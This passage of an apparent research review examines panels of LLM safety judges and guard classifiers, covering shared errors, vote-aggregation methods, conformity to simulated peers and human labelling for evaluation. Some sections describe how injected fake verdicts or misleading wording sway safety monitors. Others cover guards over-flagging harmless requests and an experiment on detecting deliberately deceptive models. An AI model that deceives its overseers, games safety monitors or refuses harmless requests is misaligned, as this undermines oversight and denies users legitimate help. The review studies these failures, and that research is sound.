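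If a popular safety dataset has many harmful requests containing "kill" and few harmless ones, every guard trained on it may learn to flag the word, even in harmless requests. Ferrao and colleagues found false alarms of this kind in their own classifier, but they didn't show that other guards make the same errors on the same requests. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Kohli compared models by the safety data they were trained on, so we can't tell from their results whether sharing that data makes guards fail together.

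Guard models trained on labels from the same few models could inherit one model's misreading of a policy. If the labeling model passes the cheerful text from the supposed grandson because it doesn't mention money, every guard trained on those labels will tend to pass such texts. Many of Qwen3Guard's training labels, for instance, came from votes among Qwen models.

Kim and colleagues give indirect evidence about labels made by a model. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the grading model's company. Labels made by a model can therefore hide the errors that other models share with it. The experiment didn't test whether guards inherit these errors.

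Models trained similarly to refuse requests might all flag whole topics, such as questions about medication doses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the effect is not uniform. In the study, six general models labelled requests as safe, unsafe or "dual-use" (able to serve good or bad ends). Of 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 81% safe and Gemma 3 27B labelled 13% safe. Of 56 requests about violence, crime and similar topics, no model labelled more than about 7% safe.

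Developers seem to have taught their models to respond similarly to requests involving overt violence and quite differently to requests for advice. The models could agree about violence without making any errors, since most of those requests were probably harmful. Because they disagree about advice, a panel of them wouldn't automatically share one model's caution. The disagreement may also mean that they are applying different policies.

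### When models agree with each other more than with people

Agreement among models can look high even if they barely share a standard. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had the six models judge whether answers were safe. On English answers to the advice requests, the models gave the same label 74% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the answers unsafe, while the others accepted far more of them. If five judges always said "safe" and a sixth always said "unsafe", 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would still agree on every answer. Agreement would be 67%, even though no judge distinguished one answer from another.

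On answers to the requests about violence, raw agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60, so the judges did tend to single out the same answers. The study can show that raw agreement is misleading, but it can't show which judges were closer to human judgement because no people labelled the answers in either group.

The main comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, with each answer rated by three people and five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. The ratings concern the quality of answers, so they're only indirect evidence about harm. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

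| What the raters scored | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contained invented claims | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

When rating language and invented claims, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did. But a model and a person agreed only 58% as much as two people did on language, and 66% as much on invented claims. Someone who saw only the models' scores would have no reason to suspect a problem. A model and a person agreed 88% as much as two people did on whether the answer did the task, which raters could check against specific requirements.

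The gap also varied by language, and was largest in Bengali and almost absent in Telugu. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that models diverge from human judgement in any language where they had little training text, although the samples for individual languages were small.

A clear policy might narrow the gap in screening. Whether a request asks for a working exploit is closer to the checkable question about the task, while whether a joke demeans a religious group is closer to the question about acceptable language. On requests like the joke, a unanimous verdict may reflect only the models' shared view of what is offensive.

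Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether averaging the judges' scores brings them closer to human ratings. They compared each average with the mean rating of two people, and used the third person's rating as the benchmark. They report angles, which the table shows as approximate correlations. The column for an unlimited panel is their extrapolation.

| What the raters scored | One model | Average of five models | Unlimited panel | One other person |
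|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Whether the answer contained invented claims | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The researchers stress that no number of such models would match a person on the last two questions. The table shows that averaging five models closed most of the gap, so a panel was well worth using instead of one typical judge. But the benchmark is a single person, and averaging several people's ratings would raise it too.

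The models did worse on health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When choosing the better of two answers, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445 but with people at only 0.128. The dataset pools its human raters, so it can't be used to measure how often two people would have agreed on the same answers.

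## Corrections for members that err together

An operator who suspects that a panel's members share errors can try to correct for this when combining their votes. Some corrections use only the votes, while others also need each member's forecast of the vote or some human labels.

### Estimating error rates from votes alone

To weight members by accuracy, an operator needs their error rates, and estimating these normally requires reference labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without reference labels. They were working on patient records, where the true answer to a question is often unknown.

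The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority verdicts, and measures each member's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to weight the votes, which gives new labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

This can work because an operator can infer how accurate independent members are from how often they agree. Suppose three such members are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of requests, and each is equally accurate on harmful and benign ones. The first two will agree on 74% of requests, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Only one set of accuracies above 50% produces those three figures, so the operator can calculate the accuracies from the votes alone. The operator must assume that the members are better than chance, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement.

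The calculation fails if the members' errors are linked. Suppose two guard models built on the same base model always give the same label and are right 80% of the time, while a third, independent member is right 90% of the time. Each guard then agrees with the third member on 74% of requests. From these agreement rates, the method estimates the guards' accuracy at 100% and the third member's at only 74%. A plain majority vote would also follow the two guards every time, but it wouldn't give the operator a false estimate of their accuracy.

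The errors of Kohli's nine judges were less closely linked than this, but estimating the judges' error rates from their votes still recovered little of the accuracy that the panel had lost to shared errors.

### Modelling the links between members

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the independence assumption. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets align. Each member has its own tendency to vote "harmful", and each pair of members has a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two vote "harmful" together more often than their separate tendencies would explain. If Jⱼ is 1 when member j votes "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the log-odds that a request is harmful are:

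log-odds = b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ cⱼₖJⱼJₖ

The second sum runs over all pairs of members, and cⱼₖ is the pair's coupling on harmful requests minus its coupling on benign ones. If the couplings are the same for both kinds of request, the pair terms are zero and the rule is a weighted vote whose weights account for the couplings. If they differ, the rule is quadratic, so two votes together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

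For example, suppose two guards each have 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. They catch harmful requests independently, but most of their false alarms come from the same alarming words, so both flag the same 8% of benign requests. The table shows how much each pattern of votes should multiply the odds that a request is harmful.

| Votes | Share of harmful requests | Share of benign requests | Odds multiplied by | If errors were independent |
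|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "harmful" | 81% | 8% | 10.1 | 81 |
| One of each | 18% | 4% | 4.5 | 1 |
| Both "benign" | 1% | 88% | 0.011 | 0.012 |

If 1% of traffic is harmful, a request that both guards flag has a 9% chance of being harmful, but a method that assumes the guards err independently would estimate 45%. The second "harmful" vote adds little evidence because a word that causes one guard to flag a harmless request usually causes the other to flag it too.

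Balasubramanian and colleagues give a more extreme example with three members, in which assuming independence puts the probability of one label at 97% for a particular pattern of votes, when the true probability is 4%. But two of the members are wrong far more often than right, and that pattern occurs on only about one item in 400.

Their experiments are more informative. Ten models, including three from the Claude 4.5 family and three Llamas, judged whether passages answered a question, whether online comments were toxic and whether news summaries were accurate. The researchers fitted each method without labels and used human or known labels only to score the results. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 trials.

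| Test | Plain majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

Gains of six to ten points over the weighted vote are large for a method that needs no labels. Most of the gain comes from allowing for links between members, since the quadratic rule in the last column adds little to the simpler version. On summaries, the quadratic rule did slightly worse than the simpler version, even though the couplings differed greatly between good and bad summaries. With ten members, the quadratic rule estimates 111 numbers from the votes, compared with 21 for a method that assumes independence, and the summaries test had the fewest items to learn from.

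The paper doesn't compare any of these methods with the best single judge, so the Ising panel may still be worse than one good model. It also reports only accuracy. On the summaries, about half of which were accurate, the plain majority vote did barely better than chance. Weighting the votes raised accuracy by nearly 18 points, which suggests that the judges strongly favored one answer and that much of the improvement came from correcting the threshold. The toxicity test is closest to screening, but half of its 4,000 comments were toxic, and the human raters were fairly divided on half of all the comments.

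The fitted couplings can also help an operator choose members. On toxicity, the average coupling between models from the same company was 0.44 to 0.57 for the three companies reported, compared with 0.30 between models from different companies. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus were the most tightly linked pair in all three tests. The gap between companies was much smaller on relevance, so an operator would have to fit the couplings on requests instead of reusing couplings from another task.

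### Comparing votes with predicted votes

The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, so each member must also predict how the others will vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed the rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* and tested it by asking people for their own answer to a question and for the share of others they expected to give each answer.

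One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, since it is a large and historic city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of "yes" votes was therefore higher than the actual share, so the rule picked "no".

Suppose that 60% of a panel labels the programmer's question about killing a child process harmful, and that the members predicted, on average, that 75% would. "Benign" wins despite being the minority answer, because it got more votes than predicted (40% against 25%).

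*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) explains why this can be the right answer. In its model, respondents know how the vote would split if a given answer were true, but not which answer is true. Each respondent also gets a private signal, which on a panel is the member's own reading of the request.

Suppose 90% of members would read a request with this wording as harmful if it were harmful, and 60% would if it were benign. Before reading it closely, members assign odds of 4 to 3 that such a request is harmful. By Bayes' rule, a member that reads it as harmful then assigns a two-thirds probability that it is harmful and predicts that 80% will vote "harmful". A member that reads it as benign assigns a 25% probability that it is harmful and predicts 67.5%. If the request is benign, 60% vote "harmful", which is below the average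 prediction of 75%, so the rule picks "benign". If the request is harmful, 90% vote "harmful", which is above the average prediction of about 79%, so the rule picks "harmful".

The model requires only that a "harmful" reading be more common when the request is harmful than when it is benign. This condition is weaker than Condorcet's and allows the majority to be wrong. But the rule also needs an informed minority that foresees the majority's error. In the example, the members that vote "benign" predict that about two-thirds of the panel will disagree with them. If they instead predicted only 25% "harmful" votes, the average prediction would fall to 58%, and the wrong majority would win. The experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that language models often do overestimate how many others share their view.

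The rule sets a different threshold for each question. In a panel of five with the predictions above, "harmful" needs four votes to win instead of a simple majority of three. If the members vote independently at the stated rates, the panel then wrongly flags 34% of benign requests with such wording instead of 68%, and misses 8% of the harmful ones instead of 1%. In one of Prelec and colleagues' studies, art professionals judged whether works cost more than $30,000, and the rule lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

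With people, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted close votes and the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

### The truth serum on code reviews

Language models haven't shown the same benefit. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the surprisingly popular rule did not reliably make models' answers more accurate. Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested the rule together with Bayesian truth serum, an older, related method. Bayesian truth serum gives people higher scores for predicting the vote accurately and for giving answers that prove more common than predicted, so that honest answers score best.

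Four language models judged 871 code-review items. Every variant of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, and a smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern. The difference on code reviews was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.0039 and 0.031. Each variant seems to have overturned the majority verdict on only six to nine items and been wrong every time, since an exact test would give these p-values in that case.

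Calibration improved, however. In a well-calibrated panel, 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. The truth-serum variants reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 21% to 32% compared with majority voting. Liu thinks the adjustment that somewhat reduces accuracy also makes overconfident verdicts less confident. Better calibration could help an operator decide which requests to send to a person, even if the majority vote still supplies the label.

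Liu blames the loss of accuracy on shared pretraining and on models not responding to rewards as strategic human voters do. Asking a model to predict the vote doesn't create an informed minority if all members learned the same thing. With only four voters, it is also hard to tell when the vote differs meaningfully from the prediction, since the vote share can only move in steps of 25 points.

### Correcting a known bias with human labels

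Jain and colleagues used human labels to correct their fourteen judges' bias towards approving feedback on students' programs. The bias was hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

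The minority veto described earlier lowers the threshold for rejection to four votes out of fourteen, which corrects for judges that approve too readily. If a panel of guard models instead raises too many false alarms, letting a minority flag a request would produce even more of them. An operator needs human labels to find out which error the panel tends to make.

The second correction is a regression that estimates how much of each model's feedback is valid. It uses the fact that a judge's approvals come from two sources, valid feedback that it correctly accepts and invalid feedback that it wrongly accepts. The same reasoning applies to a request classifier:

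share flagged = h × recall + (1 − h) × false-alarm rate

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful. The classifier in the earlier example has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and it flags 1,080 of 10,000 requests, or 10.8%. Solving for h gives 1%, or 100 harmful requests, which is correct. But the result doesn't show which of the flagged requests are harmful, so this correction can measure the amount of harmful traffic but can't improve the labels on individual requests.

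When harmful requests are rare, the estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the rate on today's traffic were actually 10.5%, the classifier would flag about 1,130 requests, and the operator would estimate 162 harmful ones instead of 100.

Jain and colleagues fitted the equation to all fourteen judges and all fourteen models that wrote feedback, using human labels for some of those models' feedback. Without any human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 percentage points, because all the judges approved too much feedback and the regression counted their approval as evidence that the feedback was good. Labels for one model's feedback made the regression as accurate as the best voting rule, and labels for five models' feedback reduced the error to 1.2 points, versus 2.8 for the minority veto.

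That comparison favors the regression in one respect. The regression was fitted on five of the six labelled models and tested on the one left, so its "maximum" error is an average of single results, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest error across six models. The comparison also favors the veto, because the researchers chose its four-vote threshold using the same labels on which they scored it. Labelling the feedback from the five models they added took about 200 hours of human work.

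The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model's feedback. For requests, this would mean that recall stays the same as people try new topics and disguises, which seems unlikely.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer-prediction scoring sounds similar to asking a model what its peers would conclude, but it does a different job. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to score models' answers without knowing the correct ones. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is:

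score = log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

If the second answer doubles the probability that the expert assigns to the first, the model that gave the second answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer contains information about the world that also helps predict other models' answers. The expert doesn't have to be able to answer correctly itself, so it can be much smaller than the models it scores.

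In the main training experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Choosing the preferred answers with a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

Small experts also did well at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than a hundred times larger than the experts. The researchers argue that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and relies on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and earns a lower score.

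The scores are less useful for telling whether an individual answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A judge with 7 billion parameters that rated the answers directly reached 0.24. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether a request breaks a policy is probably closer to the humanities and general knowledge than to mathematics.

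The method was also designed for long answers that include reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words. A one-word label gives the expert very little information, and a label that matches the other members' labels will tend to score well whether or not it is right. The method's theory guarantees at most that models do best by reporting their actual judgments, and those judgments can all contain the same mistake.

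It can also fail when several models are deceptive at once. When two or three of the four participants were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Errors that every member makes

Suppose all five members label the programmer's question harmful, and each predicts that the others will do the same. A request that is harmful could produce the same votes and predictions, so no formula that uses only those can distinguish the two requests. The surprisingly popular rule can't pick "benign", because nobody voted for it. A veto needs at least one dissenting member, and more than a quarter of the invalid feedback in Jain and colleagues' study got past all fourteen judges.

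The Ising model is a partial exception in theory. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which the members agree strongly on one kind of item, sometimes on the wrong label, and are more divided on the other. If they agree strongly on harmful requests, the best rule flags every request with a very lopsided vote, including those that nearly all members call benign. But the model fits the votes equally well if the names "harmful" and "benign" are swapped, so the operator needs outside information to decide which voting pattern belongs to harmful requests.

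Human labels provide that information because they don't depend on the members' votes. With enough labels, the regression's estimate of a total can account for errors that every judge makes, but the regression can't be used to identify the requests where those errors occur. To find them, a person has to check requests on which the panel is unanimous. Jain and colleagues suggest that future work could save effort by labelling the items on which judges disagree most, but an operator who labelled only those would miss every unanimous mistake.

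How many requests a reviewer must read to find an error depends on the type of error. In the earlier example, a panel of three whose members all err together on 6% of requests unanimously flags about 680 out of 10,000. Nearly 600 of those are benign, so a reviewer who reads 20 will find about 17 false alarms. The panel also unanimously passes about 8,200 requests, of which only six are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 1,400, on average, to find one.

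## When every member sees the same misleading cue

Some of the errors that panel members share come from training. Others can arise just before the vote, when all the members are given the same misleading text. For example, an earlier filter may have left the note "flagged as harmful" in the prompt, or the members may see one another's draft verdicts.

Suppose three members each have a false-alarm rate of 10% and err independently. Their majority then flags 2.8% of benign requests. Now suppose a mistaken note accompanies 5% of those requests and raises each member's false-alarm rate on them to 90%. The majority flags 97.2% of the requests with a note, compared with 90% for a single member, because voting amplifies errors when members are wrong more often than right. Across the 9,900 benign requests in the earlier example, the panel's false alarms rise from 277 to 744. The members' error correlation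 on benign traffic rises from 0 to 0.25, but an operator who tested them only on requests without notes would still measure 0.

### Six models and six simulated peers

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested this on six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model first judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message with one line from each of six peers. The researchers wrote these lines themselves instead of using the panel's real votes. All six peers gave the wrong label in the main condition and abstained in the control condition. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

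The items, 200 from each of six datasets, included requests, answers, lines of dialogue and descriptions of everyday actions. All six models called the request "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they judged it alone, but unsafe after the peers called it unsafe.

The table gives percentages. The independence column shows how often the panel would flag benign items if each model kept its own false-alarm rate but erred independently of the others.

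| What the models saw | False alarms, average model | False alarms, panel | Panel if errors were independent | Misses, average model | Misses, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4 | 21.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Six silent peers | 56.5 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Six wrong peers | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 22.1 | 7.7 |

When no peer asserted a label, either because the models judged alone or because the peers abstained, the panel raised fewer false alarms than its average member. The panel flagged every benign item in all six datasets when the peers asserted the wrong label.

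When the models judged alone, their errors had an average correlation of 0.33, so the six members amounted to about 2.3 effective votes. But this correlation didn't cause the collapse. The independence column shows that, at the false-alarm rates the message produced, six models with fully independent errors would also have flagged everything.

The average is 87.5% when five models flag every benign item and the sixth flags a quarter of them. The sixth was probably the larger Qwen, which mostly ignored the peers in a separate analysis of three datasets. Its votes did not change the panel's verdicts because the other five outvoted it.

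Fewer wrong peers had a smaller effect. In a test of four models, one wrong peer added about 12 points to the share of correct "safe" verdicts that flipped, and with six wrong peers the share reached 96%. Models abandoned 85.7% of their "safe" verdicts even on benign items that they had scored 0 out of 10 for harm.

### Pushes towards "unsafe" and towards "safe"

The wrong peers called benign items unsafe and harmful items safe, but this barely increased how often the panel judged harmful items safe. Hu and Qu measured how often each model switched from the verdict it gave with silent peers when the peers asserted the opposite label. On three of the datasets, the models switched from "safe" to "unsafe" in 75.3% of cases and from "unsafe" to "safe" in 16.8%.

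| Model | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% of 663 | 1.6% of 1,126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% of 423 | 18.4% of 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1% of 861 | 95.6% of 939 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.5% of 733 | 17.2% of 1,067 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% of 24 | 0% of 1,776 |
| OLMo 2 7B | No cases | 0% of 1,800 |

The overall gap depends heavily on which models were on the panel. Gemma and OLMo account for 44% of the cases in the last column and never switched to "safe". The other four switched to "safe" in about 30% of their cases. Only Mistral and Llama both lean strongly towards caution and have plenty of cases in each direction. The smaller Qwen followed the peers whichever label they gave. Safety training may have made some models more likely to follow a warning than a reassurance, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

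These differences explain the miss rates. When the peers called harmful items safe, the smaller Qwen usually agreed, but the other models outvoted it. The panel's miss rate might not stay low with other cues, because a majority vote can't correct for a cue that sways four of the six models. A different message that vouched for harmful items moved that many towards "safe".

### The unusually high starting rate

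The models flagged 36.4% of benign items before they had read any message, far too many for a usable filter. The choice of items accounts for some of this. One dataset, XSTest, includes benign prompts written to look dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The six datasets also define "harmful" differently, but the models were given no policy and answered the same general question about every item. Some of the false alarms may therefore be disagreements over the definition.

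But the rise to 56.5% came from asking again with six silent peers in the prompt, not from the items, which were the same in both rounds. On three of the datasets, Gemma's average harm score for benign items rose from 0.6 out of 10 to 7.6, although no peer had expressed a view. With silent peers, Gemma and OLMo flagged nearly everything in those datasets, and two such models would contribute up to 33 of the 56.5 points. The panel flagged 54.2% of the benign items from Aegis, a general moderation dataset, compared with 42.0% of those from XSTest, whose prompts are deliberately misleading.

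The panel therefore often had two "unsafe" votes before any peer asserted a label, and needed only two more to flag an item. A panel of steadier models might not have reached 100%.

Hu and Qu also ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models, with up to 40 benign items from each of three datasets. With silent peers, these models flipped fewer than 10% of their "safe" verdicts, so they were steadier than the open models when asked again. With wrong peers, GPT-3.5 Turbo flipped all of its verdicts and GPT-4o mini flipped 78–95%, depending on the dataset, but GPT-4.1 mini flipped only 8–20%. GPT-5.4 mini, the newest of the four, flipped 12–58%. The effect therefore also occurs in steadier models, but its size varies too much for an operator to assume that the 100% figure applies to another panel.

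### Why a model can't filter out its own bad revisions

An operator might let members revise their verdicts and then discard the revisions that made things worse. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why this is difficult. With only two labels, a revision is harmful if the first verdict was right and beneficial otherwise. To decide whether to block a revision, the system therefore has to know whether the first verdict was right, which is the problem it was trying to solve.

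The system could still use the model's confidence or internal activations to guess whether an answer is right. Hu tested such signals on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC stopped rising at about 7 billion parameters, though the largest model had 72 billion.

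A filter that caught about 95% of the harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier trained on the models' written reasons did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46.

Hu collected 452 revisions in that last test, of which 333 were harmful, so accepting them all would have lost at least 214 correct answers on balance. Keeping every first answer would have avoided the loss without any filter. A filter that let through 5% of the harmful revisions and a fifth of the beneficial ones would have gained at most seven correct answers over keeping every first answer. The balance of beneficial to harmful revisions would be better on a real panel, because Hu constructed the peers so that they always disagreed with the model. Real peers disagree more often when the model is wrong, provided they are reasonably accurate.

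Asking the model to reconsider its answer has a similar drawback. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four open models questions from seven datasets, along with answers from six simulated peers. When all the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 63.9% of their correct answers. Adding a step to reconsider cut this to 41.2%. But when all the peers were right, the models corrected 52.7% of their wrong answers without the step and only 33.4% with it. The step made the models less likely to change their answers, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

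Wrong peers also made the models' mistakes more alike. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of the models' answers that had been wrong in a different way changed to the peers' answer.

### Discussion before the vote

In these experiments, the peers gave only labels. A real discussion can include arguments, which might correct mistakes that a vote would not. But Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that most of the benefit people attribute to discussion comes from having several answers to count. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, then either voted immediately or first revised their answers over two, three or five rounds in light of the others' answers.

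| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Immediate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

These are averages over the seven tests. On the test closest to judging harm, which used human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the best form of debate instead beat the vote by 2.0 points with Qwen and 4.3 with Llama. But it was the best of nine forms of debate, and no method scored above 54%, so this is weak evidence that debate would help models classify harmful requests.

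Discussion has a clearer advantage when members know different things. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave each model different clues, so that a team could find the right answer only by sharing them. They describe the discussion with three rates. A member that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c, and then adopts it privately with probability a. The third rate, γ, measures how much more often visible dissent leads members to the right answer than away from it. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the small share of correct members by:

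1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows if this number is above 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, the minority can win only if members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold. Telling the models to answer honestly made discussion more helpful. Switching off their step-by-step reasoning did too, because models that reasoned were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well.

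Members of a screening panel usually have no private information, since they all read the same request and policy. If one member has extra information, such as the account's earlier messages, the operator can pass it to the others without revealing that member's verdict. Every member then reads it, so an error in it could mislead them all.

### Keeping verdicts apart

An operator can avoid most of these problems by giving each member the policy and the request in a fresh conversation and recording its verdict before any discussion. Those verdicts can still be used for a vote that the discussion hasn't influenced. Hu and Qu point out that separate conversations would block the kind of message they tested, although they didn't test that design. Trying to correct the verdicts afterwards is less reliable, since telling the smaller Qwen to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts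 that the peers had changed.

Members shouldn't see labels from any other source either. In a two-stage system, the second model should receive the request but not the first model's score or the fact that the first model flagged it as suspicious.

Models can still follow a wrong label when the name of whoever gave it is removed. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted six lines giving a wrong answer, such as "The answer is B", between two attempts at a question, without attributing them to anyone. Six small open models then abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check their work. Some of this was instability, because the models abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers even when the inserted lines gave the right one. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the figure from 66.5% to 79.4%, so most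 of its effect didn't depend on a speaker.

A predicted-peer prompt should therefore never contain a supposed verdict. If it says "Most models consider this request harmful; would your peers agree?", the model may repeat that verdict. A neutral prompt would ask "How many of these five models will label the request harmful?" A single statement of a verdict would probably have less effect than six repeated lines, but it can only make the forecast worse. A sample answer in the formatting instructions can also bias the forecast, so it is safer to give only the permitted range, from 0 to 5.

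Even in separate conversations, every panel member has to read the same request. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that misleading wording can sway several safety judges at once, and that combining their verdicts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

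## Testing whether a method beats one good classifier

A team can test whether a panel or a predicted-peer prompt would improve its filter by having people label several thousand requests, running every method on those requests at the same false-alarm rate, and checking whether the difference in results could be due to chance. Published results can't answer this question for a particular filter because the answer depends on its policy, its traffic and the available models.

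### Labels from people who haven't seen a verdict

The team needs one set of requests for choosing models and thresholds, and another for the final test. In the examples below, each set has 500 harmful and 5,000 benign requests. The benign requests should come from a random sample of ordinary traffic. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding 500 harmful requests in a random sample would mean reading 50,000, so most of the harmful requests will have to come from user reports, hired testers and public datasets. They shouldn't come mainly from requests that the current filter blocked, because that would make the filter look far better than it is. All paraphrases of a request should go in the same set, so that the final test contains no rewordings of requests used for tuning.

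Two people should label each request under the written policy without seeing any model's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that showing people a model's labels saved no time and changed the labels they chose. In the study, 410 people tagged quotations from community meetings with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, and some of them saw a model's suggested tags. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident and took longer than those who didn't, though part of the extra time went on a question about the suggestions. They also adopted many of the suggested tags, so the model scored significantly higher against their labels than against the labels of people who had worked unaided.

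Experts are also swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who assigned topics to transcripts agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone, and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. But labels that have shifted towards one model's answers aren't a fair test of whether that model beats another.

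Annotators in the study by Schroeder and colleagues took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions. At that speed, 11,000 requests would take each of the two labellers about 166 hours, although plainly harmless requests should take much less time.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a less laborious way to label cases for a test about rules in official documents. AI tools had helped to produce the first labels, so two people relabelled the cases without seeing those labels. They both labelled 20 of the cases and split the rest, and a third person settled the disagreements. They agreed on the decision in 80% of the shared cases, but on exactly which clauses decided it in only 15%. People who label requests should also record which clause of the policy each request breaks. If they often agree on "harmful" but cite different clauses, the policy probably needs rewriting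 before anyone tests a classifier on it.

The team should also measure how well people match each other's labels, since no method can be expected to match labels on which people disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one annotator at a time, treats the majority label of the others as correct, and compares both the model's label and the absent annotator's label with it. This needs at least three annotators per request, so the team might do it on a few hundred requests. The sample should include plenty of harmful requests because, according to the paper, a model that always gives the same label can pass the test when 89% of items have that label.

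### Why agreement among models can't replace those labels

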